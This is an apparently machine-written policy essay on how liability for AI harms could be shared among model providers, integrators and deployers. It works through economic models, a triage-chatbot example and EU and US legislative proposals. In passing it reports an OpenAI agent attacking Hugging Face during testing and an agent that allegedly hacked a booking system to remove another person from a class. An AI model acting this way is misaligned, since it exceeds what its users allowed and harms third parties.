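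If only one company can prevent the harm, both main kinds of liability in theory lead it to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, as Shavell (2005) explains in *Liability for Accidents*. Under strict liability, taking these precautions saves the company money. Under fault-based liability, skipping one would make it liable. But a court applying a fault rule must know which precautions were worthwhile and whether the company took them. If the court cannot observe a precaution, such as how carefully engineers checked the training data, the company can skip it without becoming liable.

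### The least-cost avoider

If several companies could prevent the harm, Calabresi's approach puts the loss on the "least-cost avoider", the one that can prevent it most cheaply. Suppose the triage chatbot misses heart attacks when patients describe their pain as "pressure". The model provider could retrain the model for €200,000, or the integrator could spend €5,000 on a rule that sends all such patients to emergency care. If either measure would solve the problem completely, the integrator should add the rule, and making the integrator liable gives it a reason to do so.

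Shavell points out that placing liability on the party that can prevent an accident most cheaply assumes either party can prevent it alone. In an AI supply chain, that is often untrue. The integrator's rule works for "pressure" but not for descriptions that nobody has thought to test. The provider may be able to make the model better at judging symptoms in general, but it cannot test every product built on the model. If both kinds of work are worthwhile, a liability rule that singles out one company will leave some of the work undone.

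### When both companies should take care

Suppose a chatbot might cause a loss of €1,000, and the provider and the integrator can each take a precaution that costs €20.

| Who takes care | Cost of care | Chance of harm | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | €0 | 10% | €100 | €100 |
| One company | €20 | 5.5% | €55 | €75 |
| Both | €40 | 1% | €10 | €50 |

The best result is for both companies to take care. If only the integrator is liable, it spends €20 to reduce its expected loss by €45. The provider bears none of the loss and spends nothing, so the total cost is €75. If the companies share the loss equally, each precaution saves the company that takes it €22.50, half of the €45 reduction. That is more than the €20 the precaution costs, so both take care and the total cost falls to €50.

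Equal shares no longer give either company enough reason to take care if care becomes slightly more expensive. If care costs each company €25, the total cost is €60 when both take care, €80 when only one does and €100 when neither does, so it is still best for both to take care. But each company would spend €25 to save itself €22.50, so neither does. Sharing the loss equally is then worse than making the integrator bear all of it.

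| Who pays for the harm | Result if care costs €20 each | Result if care costs €25 each |
|---|---|---|
| Only the integrator | Integrator takes care, total €75 | Integrator takes care, total €80 |
| Both, in equal shares | Both take care, total €50 | Neither takes care, total €100 |
| The careless company | Both take care, total €50 | Both take care, total €60 |

The problem grows with the number of companies. If five companies shared the loss equally, each would save only €9 by taking a precaution that prevented €45 of harm. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a similar effect. In its model, companies that deploy AI spend less on checking their systems when they have to pay for a smaller share of the harm, and they stop checking if they pay for none of it.

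### Charging the careless company

The last rule in the table makes a company pay the whole loss if only that company skipped a worthwhile precaution. If both companies were careful or both were careless, they split the loss equally.

Suppose care costs each company €25. If the integrator is careful, a careless provider expects to pay €55, while a careful one expects to pay €30, made up of €25 for care and €5 for its half of the remaining harm. If the integrator is careless, a careless provider expects to pay €50, while a careful one pays only the €25 for care. The provider therefore does better by taking care whatever the integrator does, and the same is true of the integrator. The patient receives full compensation in every case, because fault affects only how the companies divide it.

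Landes and Posner (1980) reached a similar result for fault-based liability in *Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors*. If courts have perfect information, all the parties take proper care, whether or not a party that has paid damages can recover money from the others.

A party that never bears a loss has no such incentive. In Shavell's analysis, victims who always receive full compensation have no financial reason to protect themselves, unless carelessness reduces what they can claim. A hospital with an unlimited indemnity from the integrator is in a similar position, and might ignore nurses' warnings about the chatbot because the integrator would pay for any resulting harm.

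If careful companies pay nothing, the patient bears the €10 of expected harm that remains even when both companies take care. The companies would sell a chatbot worth €55 to them because their precautions cost only €50, even though its total cost, including the harm, is €60. Shavell shows that, for this reason, fault-based liability generally leads to too much of a risky activity. Splitting the remaining loss between careful companies avoids this, but it makes them pay for harm that was nobody's fault.

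The rule also depends on the court's ability to identify the careless company. Suppose the integrator is careful, the provider is not, and the court blames the wrong company half the time. Carelessness then costs the provider an expected €27.50, less than the €30 it would cost to be careful. A court that can only guess therefore gives companies the same weak incentives as equal shares. In this example, the court must be right at least 55% of the time for the rule to work. Reliable logs and replay tests help it identify the careless company, so they help prevent harm as well as explain it.

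Juries may also err consistently in one side's favour. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, describes "blame leakage" from the companies that deploy generative AI to the people who use it. If real juries do the same, companies will expect to pay for less than the harm they cause. The study suggests joint and several liability when both the company and the user were careless, partly because users usually have less money.

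Joint and several liability can affect how much care companies take. *Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability* explains that a claim is generally worth more under this rule than under one where each defendant pays only its own share. A rich provider may have to cover a bankrupt integrator's share, which gives it a stronger reason to prevent the harm or choose its customers carefully.

Establishing fault is expensive too. Estimates that Shavell cites, all from 2000 or earlier, suggest that legal and administrative costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. For small losses, a rough division of liability may be better than a precise one that costs more to work out than it saves.

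### Could the companies solve this by contract?

In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase argued that if people can bargain without cost, they will agree on the most valuable arrangement, whoever is liable at the start. This suggests that the legal rule might not matter.

Suppose only the integrator is liable and care costs €25. If the provider also took care, the integrator's expected loss would fall from €55 to €10. The integrator could pay the provider €35 to do so, and each company would be €10 better off. If they shared liability equally, they could simply promise each other to take care, since each would then expect to lose €30 instead of €50.

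Such a bargain works only if the companies know what to ask for, but as Reed and colleagues observe, none of them has a complete picture of the system. The integrator must also be able to check that the provider did what it promised, which is difficult if the integrator can see only the model's answers. A small company that has to accept standard terms cannot bargain.

A worthwhile precaution may also go unfunded when a provider has many customers. Suppose it costs the provider €1,000 and saves each of 100 integrators €45. The integrators would save €4,500 in total, but none would pay the full €1,000 alone, and each would prefer the others to pay. The provider could cover the cost by charging all its customers more for a safer model, but only if they could tell that it was safer.

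Coase's argument is also weaker if the people at risk are not part of the bargain. Patients cannot realistically pay a model provider to run more tests, so the law must first make some company bear their losses. If that company could not pay the full amount, it would have too little reason to pay its supplier for safety improvements.

### How a rule for integrators can backfire

Regulators can require safety directly instead of waiting for an accident. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) finds that a minimum standard applied only to the integrator can make the finished product less safe.

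In the simplest model, the provider brings the AI model to a certain level of safety, and the integrator can then raise it further. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the companies agree at the start how to divide the revenue. Each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds, so large improvements are disproportionately expensive.

Let *s* be the safety of the finished product and *p* the part that the provider contributed. If the companies split the revenue equally, the simplest version of the model gives these profits:

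- Provider: *s*/2 − *p*²
- Integrator: *s*/2 − (*s* − *p*)²

Without regulation, each company adds 0.25 and the product's safety is 0.50. The table compares this with two kinds of regulation:

| Minimum standard | Provider adds | Integrator adds | Final safety | Provider's profit | Integrator's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the finished product only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
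| 0.5 for the model and 1 for the finished product | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without a standard, the provider cannot leave all the safety work to the integrator, because the integrator would still add only 0.25 and both companies would lose revenue. A standard of 0.49 forces the integrator to make up the difference, so the provider can stop spending on safety and lose almost no revenue. The effect can be larger than in the table. Under the same formulas, a standard of 0.38 would reduce the product's safety to 0.38.

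Standards for both companies can make the product safer and increase both companies' profits. The companies could not achieve this through an informal promise, because each would earn more by breaking the promise while the other kept it. Laufer and colleagues argue that this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

They proved that every version of this simple model in which both companies receive part of the revenue has some weak standard that will backfire. They also solved 49,686 versions of a model in which companies choose performance as well as safety, and found the same effect when the standard was just below the unregulated level of safety and applied mainly to the integrator.

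In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer defines a "weak" standard as one at or below the level of safety companies would have reached anyway. He adds that the model does not measure the effect of any existing law or show whether liability works better than audits or taxes.

The model also assumes that the integrator can make up for whatever the provider leaves undone. That is plausible for filtering out dangerous answers, but less so for a weakness in the AI model itself. If the integrator could not meet the standard alone, the provider would have to help or lose it as a customer.

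Strict liability for the integrator would not backfire in the same way. If the integrator had to pay more as safety fell, it would add more safety, and the provider would still add 0.25, as long as the integrator stayed in business. A fault rule is riskier because, if courts asked only whether the finished product met a minimum standard, the provider could again leave the safety work to the integrator.

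### When safety affects the price of a model

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) did not find this backfiring effect. In his model, one provider supplies several competing companies, and only those companies pay for accidents. The provider decides how much to spend on safety, then negotiates its fees. Its customers can add their own safety training before they compete for sales.

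In this theoretical model, a weak standard for the finished product has no effect, and a stricter one makes the product safer. However, a very strict standard can lead companies to stop using the AI model or can drive its provider out of the market.

Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' earlier model, which simplifies costs and lacks competition and detailed bargaining. The order of events probably matters too. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies divide the revenue before the provider spends anything on safety, so the provider keeps its share even if it does less. In Tsoy's, the provider negotiates after spending on safety, and a less safe AI model earns lower fees. An integrator choosing between new AI models is closer to Tsoy's case, while one with a long contract and a provider that can change the AI model is closer to Laufer and colleagues' case.

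Even when safety affects the price, the provider may spend too little on it. If the provider and its customers have equal bargaining power and the customers pay a subscription, the provider receives only half of what its safety work saves them. It would not spend €60 on a precaution that saved its customers €100 in total, because it could raise its fees by only €50. The customers would gain by jointly paying for the precaution, but they do not do so when each negotiates separately. The provider's incentive is weaker still if it charges for each use, as many providers do, because higher fees then also lead customers to use the model less.

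Tsoy's model does support Coase on one point. If the law moves part of a fixed liability from the customers to the provider, the provider raises its fees enough to cover it, and neither safety spending nor profits change. Tsoy assumes here that the provider negotiates each customer's safety work along with its fee. That is realistic for a large hospital group with its own contract, but a provider that charges every customer the same published price cannot reward the careful ones.

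Adding new liability, rather than moving it from one company to another, gives companies more reason to prevent accidents, but it also lowers their profits, which gives them less reason to invest in the product at all. Spending on safety rises if the companies can prevent most of the accidents they must pay for, and may fall if they cannot.

The model covers frequent, limited errors, not catastrophes. It also assumes that the provider's customers are alike, that regulators enforce the rules perfectly and that AI does not let one company drive out its competitors.

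*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) examines the related question of how competition and subsidies for computing power affect consumers. It analyses a market in which two competing companies fine-tune one provider's model. In this setting, policies that encourage competition on quality always benefit consumers. Those that encourage competition on price do so only if computing or preparing data is expensive, because lower prices can give companies less reason to improve their products through fine-tuning.

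The model does not include accidents or liability, so it cannot show who should pay for an injury. But if hospitals choose triage chatbots mainly on price, integrators may have little reason to pay for extra safety work unless they are liable for the harm.

### Evidence from other industries

None of these three models uses accident data from real AI companies, but research on other industries has tested some of the same ideas.

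In *First Do No Harm?* (2008), the economists Janet Currie and W. Bentley MacLeod studied records of millions of American births between 1989 and 2001. Some states had restricted joint and several liability, so hospitals were less likely to have to pay a doctor's share of the damages. Complications during labour became less common after these reforms, as one would expect if doctors took more care once they had to pay for more of their own mistakes. This supports making the careless party pay. It is weaker evidence against letting patients claim everything from the hospital, because doctors would have the same incentive if the hospital could reliably recover their share from them.

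Evidence from small aircraft accidents suggests that holding one party liable can make another less careful. A 1994 US law ended manufacturers' liability for most accidents involving small aircraft more than 18 years old. In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found that accidents became less likely once an aircraft passed that age, and that owners and pilots seemed to take more care. A hospital might likewise supervise a chatbot less closely if the integrator always paid for any harm, although hospital managers, unlike pilots, do not risk their own lives.

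Liability may have less effect on drivers. Shavell notes that they already have strong reasons to be careful, including fear of injury and prosecution, yet car accidents account for about half of all injury and similar civil claims in the United States. He suggests that much of this litigation could be a waste, without claiming to have shown it. AI companies have reputations to protect, but their managers are rarely the people their products injure, so liability could matter more to the companies than to drivers.

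The suppliers that stopped selling implant materials in the 1990s fit Tsoy's prediction that companies may leave a market if serving it costs too much. A model provider that expected healthcare to become a major market would have more reason to stay and pay for better testing.

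## Which rule for dividing the duties works best?

Lawmakers and scholars have proposed at least five ways to divide liability for harm from an AI product that several companies built. Suppose again that a court finds the model provider in the triage case 20% responsible for the patient's €900,000 loss, the integrator 50% and the hospital 30%. Their shares are €180,000, €450,000 and €270,000. But the integrator has only €100,000, so it cannot pay the remaining €350,000 of its share. The proposals differ most over who should bear that shortfall. They also affect who has a reason to find out what went wrong.

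### Leaving it to existing law

One proposal is to add no new rules. In a European Parliament debate on 22 October 2026, Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, said the EU already had a full rulebook in the AI Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). She also argued that European developers were falling behind American and Chinese ones (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). The week before, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, had repeatedly told a summit in Dublin that the Act could deal with the risks of autonomous agents (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*).

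Some of President Trump's allies also prefer existing law, but they rely on liability more than on regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks think existing liability law would work better than new rules, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026).

Supporters can point out that general liability law adapts to new technology and that companies can divide their losses by contract. In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, the Italian law professor Andrea Bertolini (2025) accepts that the lack of a law mentioning AI does not by itself leave people unprotected. But he argues that relying on general rules makes results harder to predict and lets them differ between countries.

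In the triage case, the patient's compensation would depend on which law applied. In Florida, where each defendant generally owes only its own share, the patient would receive €180,000 from the provider, €100,000 from the integrator and €270,000 from the hospital, a total of €550,000, and would bear the remaining €350,000. In Texas, a defendant usually owes the whole loss only if it was more than 50% responsible, so the result would be the same. In England, the patient could collect the full €900,000 from any company that was liable for the injury.

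Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped to negotiate the AI Act, objects that fines under the Act can punish a company without compensating anyone. Commissioner Jozef Síkela replied for the Commission in the October debate that the Act and the new Product Liability Directive already cover certain aspects of liability. That is a good answer for the triage patient, who suffered a physical injury, but it does not help the loan applicant, whose loss was purely financial.

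In the United States, a task force that Trump had recently set up told AI developers on 9 October to disclose incidents immediately and remedy "any and all harm". It threatened unspecified consequences. As Eastland describes it, the warning concerned security incidents, so it probably would not cover a chatbot that gave bad medical advice.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Commission once thought the EU needed more rules, and in 2022 it proposed the AI Liability Directive, mainly for claims in which the injured person must prove fault. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's breach of duty had caused an AI system's harmful output.

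The loan applicant could have used both rules. Suppose the vendor had broken a legal duty to test its software on freelancers' bank statements. The applicant would have had to prove that breach, show that it had probably affected the score, and prove that the score had led to the refusal and the loss. The court could then have presumed that the breach had caused the wrong score, unless the vendor disproved it.

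Bertolini thought this presumption gave claimants little compared with what they had to prove first, and that it fitted badly with national laws that judge fault differently. A malpractice claim, for example, depends on how the doctor behaved, not on whether someone followed the AI Act. He expected judges to go back to the national rules they already knew. He ranked adopting the directive unchanged below withdrawing it, because a weak EU law would obstruct a better one later.

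Parliament's research service had also recommended a broader directive, as Agence Europe's *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability* reported in September 2024. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law. Síkela blamed national governments, saying there had been "a big reluctance" among them and no prospect of an early agreement.

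In the October 2026 debate, the Maltese Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked the Commission to bring the directive back. The centre-right was less united than Kokalari's speech suggests. Axel Voss, a German conservative, proposed an international inspection regime with compulsory testing, incident reports and liability requirements.

Reviving the withdrawn 2022 directive would not settle who bears the missing €350,000. Botero Arcila's report, published by Mozilla, separates three decisions: what kind of liability to use, how companies should share it, and how to deal with the injured person's lack of information. The directive dealt mainly with the third and left the sharing of losses to national law.

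### One party pays first

Bertolini would replace the directive with strict liability for high-risk AI. A single "operator" would compensate the injured person and then recover what it could from its suppliers. The operator is the business that controls the AI system and benefits from using it, normally the last one to deal with the victim. In the triage case, the operator is the hospital, but it would be the integrator if the patient had used an app that the integrator offered under its own name.

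EU consumer law already works in a similar way. A customer who buys a faulty washing machine can go to the shop, which must deal with the fault even if the factory caused it. Britain's rule for self-driving cars also makes one party, the insurer, pay first.

Bertolini chooses one payer mainly because joint liability does not solve every kind of uncertainty about causes. He imagines a man with AI-controlled artificial arms who dies when his car leaves the road. He may have made a mistake, the arms may have misread a nerve signal, or someone may have maintained them badly. Lawyers often discuss uncertain causes using the example of two hunters who fire at once, one of whom hits a third hunter. Both of them did the same dangerous thing, whereas the accident with the arms is more like finding a body and not knowing whether a bullet, a wolf or a falling branch killed the person.

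Bertolini argues that a court cannot simply hold everyone jointly liable in such a case, because some of them may have had nothing to do with the accident. The law could make them all liable merely for being involved with the AI, but then each would have to insure against the same accident, and the total cost of insurance would rise.

He builds on the European Parliament's 2020 draft, which allowed several operators and capped their liability. His version has one operator and no caps, since €2 million might be far too much for a smart-home device and far too little for a driverless car crash. The operator could escape liability only if the harm was caused by force majeure, an extraordinary event outside its control, or perhaps if the victim had been totally reckless.

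The operator is also better placed than its customers to pursue a supplier. Suppose ten patients each lose €20,000 through the same fault, and it costs €100,000 to prove where the fault came from. No patient could sensibly pay for the investigation alone. A hospital that had compensated all ten could recover up to €200,000 from the supplier.

But this rule can leave the hospital paying more than its share. If it pays the triage patient €900,000 and can recover only the other companies' shares, it gets €180,000 from the provider and €100,000 from the integrator. It bears the remaining €620,000, more than two thirds of the loss, although it was only 30% responsible.

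Bertolini replies that a business can insure itself and spread the cost over its prices, while an injured person usually cannot do so as cheaply. The hospital also chose to buy from the integrator and could have asked for proof of insurance. This answer is reasonable for a large hospital, but a small clinic might have only €300,000, and a patient who could claim from nobody else would bear most of the loss. The rule therefore needs compulsory insurance, which Parliament's 2020 draft included, or a right to claim from the suppliers if the first payer cannot pay.

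The operator also needs a clear legal right to recover what it pays, as Bertolini recognises, because the ordinary right to contribution covers only companies that were themselves liable to the patient.

To match the AI Act, Bertolini would prefer to make both providers and deployers liable, and he would consider joint liability between them as extra protection for the victim. This brings back some of the overlap he wants to avoid. His rule would also cover only high-risk systems, and the AI Act leaves room for argument about which systems those are. He wants someone to certify the classification in advance, so that a judge does not have to decide it after an accident.

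He counts it as an advantage that companies would seldom have to disclose evidence to the victim. That saves money, but patients often want an explanation as well as compensation. In the triage case, the hospital has good reason to investigate because it has up to €280,000 to recover. If the patient had lost €2,000, the hospital would have much less reason to investigate, and might pay and keep using the chatbot.

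### Strict liability for model developers

Socialists and Greens in the European Parliament want AI companies to answer for harm as other manufacturers do. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house, for which "we hold the manufacturer liable for damages". She wants a liability act that also covers testing and development.

The comparison to a charger maker fits the integrator better than the model provider, and EU product liability law already treats the maker of a finished chatbot that way. Imposing liability during testing, before a product is on sale, would be a bigger change. OpenAI's agent attacked Hugging Face during testing. According to Stanciuc, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

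The American law professor Gabriel Weil argued for strict liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He compares developing the most advanced AI to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives, which already carry strict liability. Compensation alone would not deter companies from risking a disaster too large for any of them to pay for, so Weil would let courts add punitive damages in smaller cases where the same conduct had also risked a catastrophe. His argument supports strict liability less strongly in the triage case, because a missed heart attack is a more ordinary kind of error.

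Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubts that courts that see AI as socially useful will impose strict liability on its makers under current law (Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*). Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, urged Congress to adopt strict liability (Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026).

If the model provider in the triage case had to pay first, it would owe the patient €900,000. It could recover €100,000 from the integrator and €270,000 from the hospital, so it would bear the remaining €530,000, nearly three times its share. It would pay for the integrator's carelessness even though it had never seen the integrator's medical training data. If the law gave it no right to recover money from the other two, it would bear the full €900,000, and they would have less reason to be careful.

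Supporters can answer that a large developer is the company most likely to be able to pay and can spread the cost over many customers. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that the leading laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility. She added that companies that host or deploy a model may also deserve a share if their choices contributed to the harm.

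Her view is most persuasive when one company supplies both the model and the product. Axios describes an Australian case in which a user asked an AI agent to get a place in a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another person from the class. If the model's developer had also built the agent, it could hardly blame an integrator or the user, whose request was harmless.

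Strict liability is harder to justify when a developer publishes its model for anyone to download. The developer may not know who uses the model, has no contract that would let it demand safeguards, and earns no fee it could raise to cover the risk.

### Bills in the US Congress

American lawmakers are considering several of these ideas, though most of their proposals are still drafts:

| Proposal | Stage | Effect on liability |
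|---|---|---|
| RISE Act, June 2025 | Introduced in the Senate | Would protect developers whose AI professionals use, if the developers disclose enough about it |
| Obernolte and Trahan's draft, June 2026 | Draft | Would block state AI laws for three years |
| Senate negotiators' draft, September 2026 | Under negotiation | Would give AI companies a duty of care and override state AI laws |
| Hawley and Murphy's bill, autumn 2026 | Introduced in the Senate | Would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking |
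| CLAIM Act, October 2026 | Draft | Would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers |

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said his bill would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. He has since introduced it with the Democrat Chris Murphy, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). The bill allows for more than one party to be at fault. But recklessness usually means going ahead despite a serious known risk, so it is harder to prove than carelessness. An integrator that never thought to test its agent might not be liable. The bill also would not help the triage patient, because it deals with hacking.

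Democrat Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act appears broader. Wu (2026) explains in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the bill aims to clarify when developers are liable for harm their agents cause. A triage patient could benefit if the final text treated the chatbot as an agent and the model provider or integrator as its developer.

The Senate negotiators' duty of care would work mainly through the government. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. That might produce useful evidence for an injured person, but it would not itself give that person a right to compensation.

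Two of the drafts would also limit state AI laws. The Senate draft would override them, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The draft by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte would block them temporarily, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Depending on the final wording, such a block could remove laws like California's AB 316, which stops companies from blaming harm on an AI system's autonomy. States' ordinary negligence law might survive because it is not specifically about AI.

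The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Supporters of any bill that has not become law by then will have to introduce it again.

### Making the professional answer

Republican Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act. It would protect an AI developer from civil liability for errors its product makes when a "learned professional", such as a doctor, lawyer or engineer, uses it to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish information about how the model works, what it is for and where it tends to fail, and keep it up to date. The protection would not cover reckless or deliberate misconduct.

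The reasoning is that a doctor is trained to judge a tool and has a duty to the patient, but can judge the tool properly only if its maker is honest about it. American law takes a similar approach to prescription drugs. A drug company generally meets its duty to warn by warning the doctor, who then decides what to prescribe.

As introduced, the bill probably would not apply to the triage case, because the patient used the chatbot without a professional. If a nurse had instead typed in the symptoms and passed on the advice, and if the nurse counted as a learned professional and both companies as developers, only the hospital would be liable. If the hospital owed only its own share, the patient would receive €270,000. If the court held it liable for the whole injury, it would pay €900,000 and probably could not recover any of it from the protected companies.

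Disclosure also does not guarantee that a professional can spot a mistake. A published test might show that a model misses 2% of heart attacks, but a nurse reading its answer cannot tell whether it has missed one in this patient. The bill's supporters could reply that the nurse can still question the patient and call a doctor. That works well if the software offers a second opinion, but badly if the hospital bought it so that nurses could spend less time on each patient.

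The comparison with drugs has limits too. A regulator reviews a new drug before doctors can prescribe it, but many AI tools that professionals use have had no such review. The drug company can also still be liable if its product is defective or its warning inadequate.

### Joint liability, with each company proving its share

Superfund, the 1980 US law on cleaning up polluted land, can make current and former owners of a site, and companies that sent waste there, pay for the clean-up even if they were careful. Each can owe the whole cost unless it proves that the damage can be divided and shows what its own share was.

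*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* suggests this law as a model for AI. Each company's share would reflect how far its deliberate choices shaped the harmful output, and the companies would be jointly liable if nobody could separate their contributions. In the triage case, the provider chose how to train the model, the integrator chose a medical purpose and the safeguards, and the hospital chose how closely to watch the results. In the article's similar example, a health chatbot gives dangerous misinformation that several companies' decisions contributed to, but no one can trace it to a single setting. If the harm was of a foreseeable kind, the article proposes that courts presume a defect, so the companies would have to prove that they had taken adequate care.

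This answers part of Bertolini's objection, because the companies would have to resolve the uncertainty. A company that had nothing to do with the injury could still avoid responsibility, but it would need evidence. For example, the model provider would have to show that its original model handled the conversation correctly.

The US Supreme Court accepted a rough division of liability in *Burlington Northern v. United States* (2009). Two railway companies had owned part of a polluted site in California. The trial judge multiplied their share of the land (19%) by the share of the time it was in use (45%) and the share of the pollution that came from the chemicals spilled there (two thirds). The result was about 6%, and the judge raised it to 9% to allow for mistakes. Replay tests on an AI system could give a court better evidence than the judge used in this case.

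The same judgment shows why Superfund's rule might not reach model providers. Shell had sold chemicals to the company that ran the site and knew that some spilled during delivery. The Court held that Shell owed nothing, because it had sold a useful product and had not intended to dispose of waste. A model provider would make the same argument about a model that its customers misused, so a law for AI would have to state clearly that it covers suppliers.

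Allowing companies to prove their shares can also reduce what the patient recovers. Suppose the provider proves that it caused exactly 20% of the harm and the hospital proves that it caused 30%. If each owes only its share, the patient is back to €550,000. A court might refuse to divide a heart attack because it is a single injury, but a better rule would avoid that question by making each company owe the patient the full amount and using the shares only to determine what the companies owe each other.

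Under that version, the provider and the hospital cover the missing €350,000 in proportion to their fault, 20 to 30. The provider adds €140,000 to its own share and pays €320,000 in total. The hospital adds €210,000 and pays €480,000.

The provider would object that it was 20% responsible but is paying 36% of the loss. This complaint is fair against the integrator, which should have had insurance, but weak against the patient, who was not at fault.

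Cost is a more serious problem. In a 1992 study of Superfund for the RAND Corporation, Acton and Dixon found that legal and other transaction costs, such as disputes over who was covered, made up 88% of insurers' spending, compared with 21% for large industrial companies. A single injury involves far fewer parties than an old waste site, but three companies with three sets of experts could still spend much of €900,000 arguing about it. If the patient receives the money first, the companies at least bear the cost of the delay.

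### The five rules compared

The table shows the results in the triage case if the model provider and the hospital can pay whatever they owe. For the RISE Act, it assumes that a nurse used the chatbot.

| Rule | Patient receives | Provider bears | Integrator bears | Hospital bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law, where each company owes only its share | €550,000 | €180,000 | €100,000 | €270,000 |
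| Hospital pays first and recovers only shares | €900,000 | €180,000 | €100,000 | €620,000 |
| Model provider is strictly liable and recovers only shares | €900,000 | €530,000 | €100,000 | €270,000 |
| RISE Act, if the hospital owes only its share | €270,000 | €0 | €0 | €270,000 |
| RISE Act, if the hospital owes everything | €900,000 | €0 | €0 | €900,000 |
| All are jointly liable and split the shortfall by fault | €900,000 | €320,000 | €100,000 | €480,000 |

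The companies' exact shares of blame matter much less to the patient under the rules that guarantee full compensation. If each company owes only its share, the patient receives less the more the insolvent company was to blame. With shares of 5% for the provider, 80% for the integrator and 15% for the hospital, the patient would receive only €280,000.

The rules also have different effects on the other two duties, to investigate and to explain:

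| Rule | Who has a reason to investigate | What the patient is likely to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Existing law | The integrator, because device law requires it, and the patient, who needs evidence for a claim | Whatever the hospital knows and a court orders the companies to disclose |
| Hospital pays first | The hospital, if it can recover enough to make this worthwhile | Possibly nothing, because the patient does not need to prove the cause |
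| Model provider is strictly liable | The provider, but it needs the hospital's logs and the integrator's version of the model | Possibly nothing, and the provider has never dealt with the patient |
| RISE Act | The hospital, mainly into how its staff used the tool | Why the nurse relied on the advice, but perhaps not why the chatbot gave it |
| Joint liability | Every company, to reduce its own share | A fuller account, but perhaps only after years of argument |

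None of these liability rules can replace a direct duty to investigate and explain. A company that wants to reduce what it owes looks for evidence against the others, and may stop once it has enough. If the companies settle, they may keep what they found confidential. The integrator's duty to investigate and the hospital's duty to tell the patient what happened should therefore apply no matter who pays.

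For a serious injury like this one, the best way to divide the money is to combine the second and fifth proposals. The hospital or its insurer would pay the patient promptly. It could then claim from the other companies, which would have to prove their own shares and help cover the integrator's shortfall. The patient would receive €900,000 without first having to prove the cause, and the hospital would end up paying €480,000 instead of €620,000. If the hospital could not pay, the patient could claim from the provider.

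The first payer can be a developer instead of a deployer such as a hospital. The developer is the obvious choice when it supplies an agent directly to the public and the agent harms someone. For a loss as small as the loan applicant's €6,000, the bank could pay at once and split the loss with its vendor later, perhaps by a fixed percentage agreed in their contract.
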